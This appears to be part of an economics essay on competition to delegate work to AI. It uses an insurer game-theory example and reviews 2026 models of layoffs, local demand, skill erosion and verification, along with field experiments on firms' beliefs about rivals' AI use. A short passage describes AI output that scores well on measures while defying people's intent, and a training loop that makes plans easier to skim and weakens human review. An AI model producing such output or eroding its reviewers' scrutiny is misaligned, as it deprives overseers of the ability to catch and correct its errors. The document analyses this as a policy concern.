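In other kinds of rivalry, customers have little to gain. Suppose an employer will buy health cover from whichever of two insurers first sends an acceptable quote. The contract is worth 100 to the winner, and the price and cover are the same whichever insurer wins. If people prepare the quotes at both insurers, each wins half the time. An insurer that delegates the work to AI pays 20 and wins 90% of the time against a rival that still uses people. If both delegate, each again wins half the time.

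| | Insurer that delegates | Insurer that keeps humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | – | 50 each | 100 |
| One delegates | 90 − 20 = 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Both delegate | 50 − 20 = 30 each | – | 60 |

Each insurer again does better by delegating whatever the other does. But when both have delegated, each wins exactly as often as before, and they have spent 40 to get there. This is a rat race, meaning costly effort to improve one's rank that leaves the ranking much as it was once everyone makes it. The loss can be larger still. An insurer would pay up to 40 for a system that wins 90% of the time, so the two could use up 80 of the 100 between them. (If part of the price is profit for the AI vendor, that part is a transfer. If the system costs the vendor only 5 to supply, the contest wastes 10 in all, and the vendor gains 30.)

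In this game, an insurer gains exactly 20 by delegating whether or not its rival has delegated, so the two decisions are not complements, even though the spending is pure waste. A flat reaction slope would therefore not be evidence that competition was harmless.

Delegation can raise total surplus if speed has value in itself. An employer whose new staff would otherwise be uninsured for a week might gain 50 from a quick quote, and total surplus would rise by 10 if both insurers delegated. But the employer needs only one quick quote. If speed is worth 30, the first insurer's delegation raises total surplus by 10, and the second's lowers it by 20.

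Most markets combine the two games. An insurer that automates its claims saves money on every policy, and competition pushes it to pass some of the saving on to customers. It may also pay for faster quotes that only change who wins a contract. Trading firms that race to act on the same news are closer to the contest.

### What would make a rival's delegation a reason to copy it

In the Cournot game, a firm gains 64 less from delegating if its rival has already delegated. To create complementarity, some other effect has to raise Birch's gain from following by over 64 more than it raises Alder's gain from going first.

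One possible source of complementarity is a change in what customers expect. When a few insurers pay claims in minutes, people may start to see a ten-day wait as a sign of incompetence. If this costs Birch another 80 in profit for as long as it keeps its reviewers, its gain from delegating rises from 70 to 150. But if the customers Birch loses all move to Alder, Alder's gain from delegating first is also larger, and delegation may still be a substitute. Complementarity is more likely in a market with many insurers, where customers' expectations shift only after several have delegated and the customers who leave Birch spread out among them.

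Debt can have a similar effect. Suppose that Birch's lenders will close it if it earns less than 300. With Alder delegating, Birch earns 256 with reviewers and 326 without them, so it survives only if it drops them. Keeping the reviewers would cost Birch its future profits as well as the 70, and those profits could easily be worth more than 64. The pressure is weaker on owners who can close a firm cheaply and invest the money elsewhere.

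If Birch does close, the customers' gain disappears too. As a monopolist with a unit cost of 28, Alder would sell 36 policies at a price of 64, which is more than customers paid when both insurers used human reviewers. Consumer surplus would fall from 800 to 648. Total surplus would still be 94 higher than at the start, but Alder would gain more than that entire increase.

Human review may also get worse as fewer firms use it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gathers evidence that people who rely on AI lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after experienced doctors had routinely used AI during colonoscopies, their rate of detecting precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Such a loss affects the clinic or insurer that uses the AI. Alder's delegation affects Birch only if it reduces the supply of skilled reviewers Birch could hire.

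The loss of junior training could do that. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models experts who divide their work between machines and novices. Sufficiently skilled experts give machines every task that machines can do, even if novices would work for free. They still hire novices for the remaining tasks, so some training continues. The complementarity would also appear only after the reviewers Alder dismissed had retired or lost their skills, because Birch can hire them until then.

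Finally, boards and investors often judge managers against their peers. If most insurers automate, a cost ratio that looked respectable last year looks poor. This comparison with peers creates complementarity only if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. In the contest for the employer's contract, the two are equal, so the rival's choice doesn't change the gain from delegating. But suppose a manager who keeps human staff after the rival has delegated also loses 15 in damaged reputation. Delegating then gains the manager 35 if the rival has already delegated, and 20 if it hasn't. Such a manager may delegate even if it makes the shareholders poorer.

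### When competition leads to too much delegation

A firm's profit overstates its contribution to society if the firm earns it partly by serving customers whom its rivals would have served anyway. Economists call this business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, studied it in firms that pay a fixed cost to enter a market. In a market for an identical product with N firms, one more entrant changes total surplus by approximately

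the entrant's profit + N × (price − marginal cost) × (change in each existing firm's sales).

If the entrant reduces existing firms' sales and those firms were pricing above marginal cost, the second term is negative, so entry continues past the best number of firms. In a Cournot market with linear demand, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 when eight would be. The waste is small relative to this excess entry, at 7.8% and 3.8% of the largest surplus the market could produce if entry cost nothing.

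Delegating resembles entering a market when a firm pays a fixed cost partly to take or win back customers. In the insurers' Cournot game, Birch gains 70 by following Alder, but total surplus rises by only 46. If switching cost Birch 310, it would still follow, although total surplus would be 14 higher if it didn't. Business stealing would then lead one firm too many to delegate, but total surplus would still be 84 higher than if both firms kept human review.

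Price effects can also cause a net loss. As Greenwald and Stiglitz explain, they cancel out only if buyers and sellers take prices as given, demand equals supply, and prices reflect what resources would be worth in their next best use. The last condition may not hold for Birch's reviewers. Suppose that the review cost of 12 per policy is all reviewers' pay, so that the reviewers at both firms start out earning 480 in total. Total surplus rises by 204 if they move straight to other work that is just as good for them. If their next jobs instead pay less than 276 in total, and are no more pleasant, they lose more than the 204 that everyone else gains. In *Inefficient Automation*, which *The AI Layoff Trap* cites, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model a related inefficiency that arises when displaced workers cannot borrow to support themselves until they find new work.

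Customers can't see how carefully an insurer handles claims until they make one. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model of such markets, sellers know the quality of what they sell, but buyers know only the average. Average quality is then much like pollution, since it affects everyone and nobody has reason to look after it. If Alder's AI system is careless, customers will pay less for any policy, including Birch's. Any small tax that raises average quality brings a net gain.

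This argument proves less than it seems to. Greenwald and Stiglitz say that imperfect information and incomplete markets describe "for practical purposes, all economies", so insurance had this kind of market failure long before AI. Such a failure could justify interventions in almost any direction. If AI decides claims more accurately than tired reviewers do, delegation raises average quality, and the same reasoning supports subsidizing delegation.

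The contest for the contract resembles a problem in the economics of information. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who will each have 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. They can trade promises of corn that apply only in one kind of weather. A person who secretly learns that the weather will be good can exchange their worthless promises of bad-weather corn for 133 more units of good-weather corn. If everyone learned the forecast at once, prices would adjust and nobody would end up with more corn. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though it would make one member rich if they learned it secretly.

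The forecast becomes useful if people can change what they plant, but Hirshleifer finds that the private gain from knowing first still far exceeds the gain from better planting. An AI system that reads the same news a second before everyone else's probably also benefits its owner far more than it benefits society. A system that spots a leaking roof before the ceiling collapses prevents damage, and its owner's profit from acting first is only part of the benefit.

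Disagreement makes the waste worse. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. No owner would pay for the race alone if they could expect to win at most $90, but several owners may pay for it together if each is convinced that their own horse is faster. In the insurers' contest, suppose each firm believes its own AI would beat the other's nine times out of ten. Each then expects to earn 70 when both delegate, although there is only 100 to win. Both would vote against a truce that would save them 40 together, so a survey of managers could find no support for a ban even where the waste was severe.

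Effort can also be wasteful when people use it to judge quality they can't observe. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, analysed how such indicators distort markets, and van Boxtel (2023), in *The Rat Race Revisited*, summarises the mechanism as firms using a costly task to screen workers. It could apply to insurers whose speed customers can see but whose competence they can't:

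1. A policy from a well-run insurer is worth 100 to a customer, and one from a badly run insurer is worth 60. There are as many of one kind as of the other, so customers who can't tell them apart pay 80.
2. Answering a day sooner costs a well-run insurer 15 per policy and a badly run one 20.
3. Well-run insurers answer two days sooner. Copying them would cost a badly run insurer 40 and raise its price from 60 to 100, so it has nothing to gain.
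4. Customers now pay 100 to fast insurers and 60 to slow ones. Well-run insurers keep 70 after paying for speed, and badly run ones keep 60.

Every insurer had 80 before. But no well-run insurer slows down, because it would then look like a badly run one and get 60. Customers in this example benefit only if they value the speed itself or can use what they learn, for instance by taking complicated risks to the better insurers.

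There is some evidence of this mechanism among employees. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) examined large law firms, where partners share income and so want to promote people who are inclined to work hard. The firms judge this inclination by billable hours, so junior lawyers work inefficiently long hours. Judging reviewers at Birch by how many claims they close could likewise push them to approve an AI system's recommendations by reflex.

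The last condition concerns the ability to correct automated systems when they fail. Catalini and colleagues describe AI output that scores well on a firm's measures but goes against what people wanted, so the harm builds up unnoticed. Using a second AI system to check the first may give false confidence if both miss the same errors. Experts also record their knowledge in a form that trains their replacements.

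Practised reviewers are a reserve for such failures, but a firm that maintains this reserve may not receive its full value. Suppose both insurers use the same AI system, which has a 10% chance of failing badly this year. Keeping a team in practice costs Birch 20. If the system failed, the team would save Birch 100. It would also save Alder 150, because Alder could hire some of its members away. The team's expected benefit is 10 to Birch, which is less than the cost, and 25 to the two insurers together, which is more. Birch therefore disbands a team that is worth keeping. Singh and colleagues identify this problem in their own model, in which part of the return on a worker's skill goes to the worker or to another employer. They also find that two identical firms can end up in different roles, where one trains people and the other draws on the shared pool.

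However, they find that competition for workers can raise investment in skill as well as lower it. If firms can't offer higher pay and workers care strongly about what a job will teach them, firms can attract workers by keeping people involved in the work. This mostly benefits workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, while a firm that only wanted a reserve against failures would train its weakest workers most. Alder could also pay Birch a retainer for access to its team, but they might struggle to agree on a price for an event that neither has seen.

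A firm can also lose effective oversight without competitors. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) with only one firm, in which paying people to stay alert for rare errors becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

### The case for ordinary competition

A firm that computerised its accounts in the 1980s put much the same pressure on slower competitors as Alder puts on Birch. Few people would now say that those competitors should have been allowed to agree to keep their ledgers on paper. In the Cournot game, an agreement to keep human reviewers would leave customers 352 worse off and the insurers 148 better off. The pressure that managers say left them no choice also forces firms to pass their savings on to customers.

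Competition may even produce too little delegation at first. Alder gains 134 by moving first, but total surplus rises by 158 because the customers' gain exceeds Birch's loss. Alder also pays to find out whether AI can handle claims, while Birch can learn from Alder's mistakes for free. Economists have traditionally argued that inventors receive too small a share of the benefits they create. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years trying to stop others from copying it, mostly without success. Hirshleifer argues that an inventor can also profit by betting on the price changes an invention will cause, and concludes that the total reward may be too large or too small.

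The argument from business stealing also has limits. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the bias towards excessive entry disappears if firms take the market price as given, even though each entrant still takes customers from others. If firms come close to taking the price as given as their numbers grow, the welfare loss approaches zero as fixed costs approach zero. Fixed costs can be low with AI because many firms rent it and pay by use. An insurer that can buy automated decisions one claim at a time, without rebuilding its computer systems, has little fixed cost to waste. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, confirm that entry tends to be excessive when firms take business from each other, but find that too few firms enter when an additional firm leads the others to sell more.

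Variety is another benefit that a firm's profit doesn't fully reflect. If some customers want an answer in minutes and others want to talk to a person, a market that offers both serves them better than one that offers either alone. In Mankiw and Whinston's model, this effect can outweigh business stealing, so too few firms enter. The benefit of variety supports Alder's decision to delegate when every other insurer uses people, and Birch's decision to keep its reviewers when every other insurer uses AI. Which effect is larger has to be measured. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts to do so, estimated how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations in 135 American metropolitan areas. A similar estimate for delegation would need to show how many of an early adopter's new customers came from rivals, and how much better served those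 new customers were.

The human review that competition removes may also be worse than what replaces it. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI is better. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Waymo's driverless cars have lower crash rates than human benchmarks, though remote specialists still assist them when the road is ambiguous. These results come from particular tasks, and a system with a better average can still fail badly on unusual cases. But where AI makes fewer mistakes, outsiders benefit from delegation too. In the Cournot game, if each automated policy reduces the harm to them by 4.25, the gain in total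 surplus doubles from 204 to 408.

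## Models of AI adoption published in 2026

In the insurers' Cournot game, demand for insurance stays the same however many reviewers lose their jobs. In two economic models from 2026, by contrast, workers who are replaced with AI then spend less at other firms. In one, every firm automates too much regardless of what it expects the others to do, while in the other, firms may automate only because they expect others to. Other work from 2026 is about skills and standards that decline as more people delegate.

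### Laid-off workers as lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, describes N identical firms that each decide how many of their workers' tasks to automate. It works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c.
2. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI into the next task costs kα, so the cost rises as a firm automates more.
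3. Each automated task puts one worker out of a job. A share η of the lost wages comes back through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of demand.
4. The firms share total demand equally. A firm that automates a task loses ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

A firm automates until the saving on the next task equals the costs it bears itself, so s − ℓ/N − kα = 0 and the share it automates is α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. Firms maximizing their combined profit would count all of ℓ and automate (s − ℓ)/k. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, provided that both shares lie between 0 and 1.

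Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. Workers recover 30% of lost wages and spend half their income on the firms' products, so each automated task reduces spending on those products by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k = 1 and five firms, each firm's share of that loss is only 0.07. Each firm therefore automates 63% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for the firms as a group.

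| Share that every firm automates | Profit per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35% | +0.061 | 0.76 |
| 63% | +0.022 | 0.56 |

Raising the share from 35% to 63% lowers the workers' income and removes almost two thirds of the firms' earlier gains. A firm with no rivals would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of demand. With very many firms, the share approaches 70%.

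Automating 63% of tasks is each firm's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. A firm gains 0.198 per task by doing so whether its four rivals automate everything or nothing. If all four also automate 63%, they lower its payoff by 0.176 but don't change what it gains from its own automation. In Cooper and John's notation, V₂ is negative (the spillover is harmful) and V₁₂ is zero (there is no complementarity). The reaction slope would be flat, as it was in the insurers' contest for a contract. Foresight doesn't help, since every firm in the model can already see exactly how layoffs reduce spending.

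### Why an agreement fails and a tax works

If the five firms agreed to stop at 35%, any firm that secretly went back to 63% would raise its own gain from 0.061 to 0.100 and lower each other firm's gain by 0.020. Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily observe how much work a rival has automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a firm that breaks the agreement doesn't undo the damage.

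An agreement among some of the firms achieves less. If three of the five maximise their combined profit, they each automate 49% of their tasks and gain 0.032, while the other two stay at 63% and each gain 0.051. An agreement covering every firm would work if it were binding and the firms could monitor one another, which is more plausible for five large companies than for five hundred small ones.

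A tax changes each firm's own calculation, so it doesn't depend on trust. A Pigouvian tax charges for the harm that an action imposes on others. Here that harm is the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals:

τ = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

A firm that pays τ on every automated task stops automating when s − τ − ℓ/N − kα = 0. The tax and the firm's own loss of sales add up to ℓ, so the firm automates the share of tasks that is best for the group, (s − ℓ)/k. In the example, a tax of 0.28 per automated task reduces automation from 63% to 35%. The government would have to measure automation, which Falk and Tsoukalas think it could do roughly from payroll and procurement records.

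Firms might still oppose the tax. Each would pay 0.28 on the 35% of its tasks that it automates, which averages 0.098 across all its tasks and exceeds the 0.061 it gains from automating. To leave firms better off, the government would have to return the money to them in payments that don't depend on how much each firm automates. Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend it on laid-off workers. If retraining raised η, each lost job would remove less demand and the tax could fall over time.

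Some better-known policies leave automation at 63% in this model. A tax on profits takes the same proportion at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A universal basic income adds the same amount to demand however much firms automate. Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation, but only to 58% even if they receive all the profits.

### Where the lost spending goes

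The example assumes that workers spend half their income on what their own industry sells. Insurance employees spend far less than that on insurance. If they spent 2%, the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to about one. Falk and Tsoukalas respond that a single-industry model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument about most of the economy, where spending lost in one place can reappear in another.

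The firms' owners could replace some of the lost spending. In the basic model, they spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half, automation would fall only to 58%. Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that wealthy people put extra income into luxuries and financial assets, and they argue that a mass-market firm can't quickly start making luxury goods. This explains why some firms would lose customers, but it doesn't show that total spending would fall, since the makers of luxury goods employ people too.

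Lower interest rates could restore more of the lost demand. Layoffs shift income towards owners, who save a larger share of it than workers do. In a frictionless economy, the extra saving pushes interest rates down until other people borrow and spend it. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the demand loss would then be a pecuniary externality and would not justify a corrective tax. They argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall enough, or when laid-off workers cannot borrow against future earnings. Their model covers a single period and has no interest rate, so the case for the tax depends on conditions the model does not include.

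Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by adding up profits and wages, which leaves out buyers' gains from lower prices. In their basic model, each firm sells the same quantity however much it automates, so weaker demand only lowers the price. When every firm automates 63% of its tasks, the price falls by 0.22 per unit, and buyers keep the revenue that firms lose. For an extension in which AI also raises output, Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the benefit of lower prices.

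The loss to society depends on what laid-off workers do next. Suppose the 30% of wages they recover comes entirely from new jobs and equals the value of what they produce there. A firm then spends 0.3 on AI to release a worker who produces 0.3 elsewhere. These amounts cancel out, so society loses the cost of installing the AI. If the worker instead finds a job as productive as the old one, society gains 0.7 minus the installation cost.

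New jobs also replace the lost spending. If jobs and benefits together replaced 60% of lost wages, ℓ would fall to 0.2. Firms would automate 66% of their tasks, and the best share for the group would be 50%. If they replaced all lost wages, both shares would be 70% and firms' choices would need no correction. If the new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because past research has found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings.

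Fortune (2026) reports that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy". George was disputing forecasts of mass unemployment, but the layoff trap requires only a lasting loss of income. If the loss is small, so is the gap it produces.

The tax also stops being useful if AI becomes very easy to install. If k fell from 1 to 0.3, firms would automate everything whether they acted separately or together, so the gap would be zero even though workers' income would be lower than before. For an economy that no longer needs much human labour, Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

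### When payroll keeps human teams profitable

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, also begin with lost wages, but in their model the loss changes which way of working is more profitable. The firms they have in mind provide local services, such as law offices and design studios, and all of them use AI. A human-augmented firm keeps its full team and has to pay it even when orders are slow. An automated firm dismisses a share d of the team and buys AI services as orders arrive. Choosing between the two therefore resembles choosing between using an AI tool and removing human judgement.

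A firm with a full team earns κ more from each additional unit of demand than one that automates, because the team can tailor and check the work. If the local market has size M, keeping the full team brings in an extra κM, which the firm compares with the extra wages. Local workers are also customers who spend a share μ of their wages in this market, so as more firms automate, the market shrinks and a full team becomes harder to pay for.

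Wages push in the opposite direction. When many firms dismiss workers, wages fall, and full teams become cheaper. Keeping a team makes other firms more inclined to keep theirs only if

κμ[w + L × w′(L)] > d × T × w′(L),

where T is the size of a full team, L is total local employment and w′(L) is how much the wage rises when employment rises by one. The bracket is the resulting increase in total wages. The left side is therefore what a full team earns from the extra spending. The right side is the increase in the cost of the workers whom an automated firm would have dismissed. In words, a firm's extra earnings from higher local spending must outweigh its extra wage costs.

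This condition gives complementarity. For both outcomes to be stable, a full team must also be worth keeping when every firm has one and not worth rebuilding when no firm does. Banerjee and Wang illustrate this with fixed wages and an AI system that can replace 37.5% of a team. With a full team's payroll set to 1, their central values are μ = 0.61, κ = 0.15 and a market of 2.61 when every firm keeps its team.

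- If every firm keeps its team, a full team brings in an extra 0.15 × 2.61 = 0.392 and costs an extra 0.375, so it is worth keeping.
- If every firm automates, the market shrinks to 2.38. A full team would bring in only 0.357 more, so no firm rebuilds one.

The tipping point comes when 48% of firms have automated. Below that share, an agreement to keep human teams would hold without enforcement, as in the earlier tipping example. Banerjee and Wang present the layoff trap as the case in which lost payroll has too small an effect to change which choice is more profitable.

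The two-outcome case looks fragile. With the paper's central figures, it arises only if AI can replace between 35.9% and 39.2% of a team. Below that range every firm keeps its people, and above it every firm automates. The most favourable figures give a wider range, from 55.1% to 63.0%. A small wage response also changes the result. If a 10% fall in employment lowers wages by about 1.6%, the central range starts at 37.9%, and the all-automated outcome in the example disappears. The market size comes from US data on professional services, where revenue is 2.61 times payroll. The results depend heavily on κ, which represents how much more human teams earn, but its value is illustrative and not measured.

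### Expectations and temporary support

Firms can't reorganise every day, so each has to guess what others will do before its next opportunity. As in the network models, a shared forecast can come true because firms act on it. In the central example, suppose that firms can reorganise every two years on average, discount future profits at 5% a year and pay nothing to switch. Banerjee and Wang's formulas then imply that if anywhere from 8% to 99% of firms still keep full teams, the city can reach either outcome, depending on what firms expect.

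Switching costs weaken this effect, because firms hesitate to make a change they may have to reverse. In the same example, each starting point leads to only one of the two outcomes if the combined cost of dismissing and rebuilding a team is more than about a third of its annual payroll.

The two models lead to different policies. The layoff trap calls for a tax that stays in place as long as the externality does, since firms would return to 63% if the government removed it. In Banerjee and Wang's example, temporary support may be enough. If every firm has automated, the first to rebuild a full team loses about 1.8% of its payroll. A payment slightly larger than that loss would persuade it to rebuild, and the payments could stop once 52% of firms had rebuilt, provided firms expected the recovery to continue. If they were pessimistic, the government might have to keep paying until nearly all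 of them had rebuilt.

A Pigouvian tax alone can fail to start such a recovery. The tax equals the harm one firm's automation currently does to others. In a city where every firm is automated, rebuilding one team adds a few customers, and the other firms earn relatively little from each, so the tax may be too small to make rebuilding worthwhile. But if many firms rebuilt at once, the gains could be much larger. Banerjee and Wang therefore supplement the tax with a temporary payment, which they call a bridge.

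The bridge probably isn't needed with their central figures. If a fully staffed firm at least breaks even, the harm from one firm's automation is at least 0.053 of payroll, so a tax of that size would more than cover the loss of 0.018.

Banerjee and Wang prove that full human teams give the city the better outcome whenever both outcomes are possible, but they assume that customers value a human team's service at least as much as an automated one. They also treat payments to a distant AI supplier as money lost to the city, which is correct for the world as a whole only if the supplier charges no more than its costs. If dismissed workers quickly find similar jobs nearby, their spending stays in the local market and the mechanism disappears.

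### When skills and standards erode

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) studies a different shared resource, the record of all workers' past work, from which AI systems learn. In the model, workers gain skill by doing their jobs. A worker who delegates to AI performs better today but learns at only a quarter of the usual rate. When workers delegate, the record fills with the AI system's own output, which contains little new information. AI then becomes less accurate for everyone, but no individual worker has a reason to prevent this.

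Cai bases the model on American wage data and on experiments in which people learned with and without AI. If all new workers start at the lowest skill level, workers end up delegating 88% of their work. A planner who took the shared record into account would choose 39%. In the long run, the planner's policy raises workers' lifetime welfare by 11.8%. But output falls while people rebuild their skills, and counting those years reduces the gain to about 0.3%. If new workers arrive with a mixture of skills, the gain is 7.2% in the long run and 1.5% when the rebuilding years are counted.

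In Cai's model, workers who start above a certain skill level do more of the work themselves and keep improving. Those who start below it delegate and remain dependent on AI, which is the "trap" in the paper's title. Even the planner leaves some workers in the trap, because they could not rebuild their skills within a normal career.

In Cai's model, workers gain less from delegating when others delegate, much as a fishing crew catches less when more boats join it on a lake. When widespread delegation lowers the quality of the record from 34.5 to 22.6, the immediate gain from delegating a whole task falls by about a fifth for a worker whose expertise is 20, on a scale where the least skilled newcomer has 13.5 and a fully experienced worker has 29.6. Workers' decisions to delegate are therefore strategic substitutes, but delegation still harms others, and everyone delegates too much.

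Much of Cai's argument depends on how little AI can learn without people. Cai accepts that AI systems can improve by practicing on their own where a computer can check the result, as in formal mathematics. A disputed back-injury claim is different, because the insurer may never find out whether its decision was right. Cai also reports that the trap gets worse when AI produces ten times as much new information as in the main version of the model, since workers then rely on it more.

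*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies game theory to the decision whether to check AI's work. Responsible users check it when the stakes require, while delegative users accept whatever seems good enough. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma, and if everyone delegates, undetected errors accumulate in work that other people rely on.

Hila treats rules about disclosing AI use as a coordination problem instead. In a small team, everyone may prefer to state where AI contributed and to give sources, as long as the others do the same. But a team can also settle into saying nothing, since a member who discloses alone is worse off. Talking it over may be enough to get the team to disclose. Hila expects a large population to need institutions, because audits and penalties change what individuals gain by delegating.

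Hila also describes "delegation lock-in", in which careful users start delegating because they can't keep up with the majority who already do. Lock-in requires complementarity, which a prisoner's dilemma doesn't guarantee, as the example of Alder and Birch showed. Hila ranks the payoffs by size but represents them only with letters, so they don't determine whether the incentive to delegate grows or shrinks as more people delegate.

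All of this assumes that people can still check what AI does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually destroys the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare times they have to take over.

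Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could carry the damage from one firm to another:

1. Tired reviewers approve plans that read smoothly.
2. Developers treat the approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next version.
3. The new version produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim.
4. Reviewers find even less reason to stop and think.

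If Alder and Birch use the same AI system, Alder's careless approvals could make it harder for Birch's careful reviewers to notice mistakes. This would be a harmful spillover outside the price system. It might also be a complementarity, since Birch has less reason to pay for review that catches fewer errors.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to slow the decline. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, or regularly do some of the work unaided. Managers can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. These measures take time, which an insurer may be reluctant to spend if its rival answers in minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has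 to authorise as they happen. Their paper brings together studies of automation and AI use but doesn't measure how quickly professional reviewers lose their skills or how strong the training loop is.

### What a model can and cannot establish

The models agree that one actor's automation or delegation can harm others, but they disagree about what it does to the others' incentives.

| | How others' choices cause harm | Effect on one's own gain from doing the same | Would an agreement to hold back last without enforcement? |
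|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Laid-off workers buy less | None | No |
| Banerjee and Wang | The local market shrinks | Raises it, if the wage condition holds | Yes, when both outcomes are stable |
| Cai | AI learns from poorer data | Lowers the immediate gain, at a given skill level | No |
| Hila | More errors go unnoticed | Could go either way | No for checking, yes for disclosure rules |

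A model can show that a counterintuitive conclusion follows from its assumptions. Falk and Tsoukalas show that firms may keep automating even when they can all see that they are destroying their own market, if each bears only a small part of the loss. Banerjee and Wang show that lost spending doesn't always create a prisoner's dilemma, so evidence that layoffs reduce demand isn't enough to establish which game the firms are playing.

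A model cannot show that its assumptions hold or how large an effect is in practice. The 28-point gap in the layoff trap depends on the values chosen for λ, η and k, so it is only as credible as those values. Falk and Tsoukalas write that the externality may remain too small to detect if workers find new jobs fast enough, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than an active crisis.

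They propose looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, which they say would be hard to explain without their mechanism. However, the insurers' profits in the Cournot game also fell when both delegated, even though demand never changed. The quantity sold would help separate the two explanations. The Cournot insurers sold more policies at a lower price. If lost wages were the cause, prices could fall without sales rising, and profits should fall more at firms that sell mainly to the laid-off workers than at firms whose customers live elsewhere.

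## Field experiments that told firms how many rivals use AI

The 2026 models differ on whether one firm's adoption of AI makes other firms more inclined to adopt it, less inclined, or neither. Between 2024 and 2025, economists ran three large experiments that can help settle this. In each, they used an existing business survey to tell a random selection of firms how many similar firms used AI, then compared those firms' later plans or actions with those of firms that were not told.

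### Why adoption that moves together proves little

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, both start using AI in the same spring. Birch may have copied Alder, or both may have been responding to something else, such as a software company halving its prices that winter or storms that left them both with many claims. Asking managers what they expect their rivals to do doesn't show which explanation is right, because a manager who is enthusiastic about AI will probably expect other firms to like it too.

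The European Central Bank (ECB) nonetheless treated a correlation of this kind as evidence of "peer pressure" in a June 2026 blog post. Firms that expected wider AI use among their peers were likely to increase their own use, which the ECB attributed to fear of a competitive disadvantage. The pattern was strongest among established firms. The ECB may be right, but the same pattern would appear if firms in fast-changing industries had better reasons to use AI and knew that their peers did too.

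To rule this out, researchers need differences in beliefs that are unrelated to a firm's own circumstances. They can create these differences because managers don't know how many of their rivals use AI. For example, two groups of similar firms might both think 10% of their rivals use AI when the true figure is 40%. If researchers randomly choose which group to tell, any later difference between the groups should be due to either the information or chance.

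### News about AI and robots in Italy

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, used a Bank of Italy survey of non-financial firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered their questions in early 2025. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Each firm reported whether it used predictive AI, generative AI or robots.
2. It guessed what share of firms of similar size in its sector, "potentially your competitors", used AI or robots.
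3. A random half of the firms then saw an estimate of the real share, which came from the previous year's survey. It ranged from 13% for larger hotels and restaurants to 61% for larger firms in one group of manufacturers.
4. All the firms predicted the share for 2027 and stated their own plans for each technology.

Firms greatly underestimated how many of their rivals used the technology. In the group that received no information, the average guess was about 13%, which was 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93% of firms guessed too low by at least 2.5 points. The real share was estimated from a sample and included firms that only planned to start using the technology by the end of 2024. These measurement issues may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

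The information raised the share of rivals that firms expected to use AI or robots in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of firms planning to use robots themselves by 6.7 points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans for AI barely changed. Among informed firms, the share planning to use predictive AI was 2.1 points higher and the share for generative AI was 0.2 points lower, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues caution that they can't rule out modest effects, because their 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI.

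Firms saw only a combined figure for AI and robots, which may have made an effect on AI harder to find. For example, a large engineering firm learned that 59% of similar firms used AI or robots, but not how many used AI, and it would have been natural for the firm to think of robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest two other reasons. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use each kind of AI, which left less room for an increase. Rivals also mostly experimented with AI, whereas firms that had robots tended to use them extensively.

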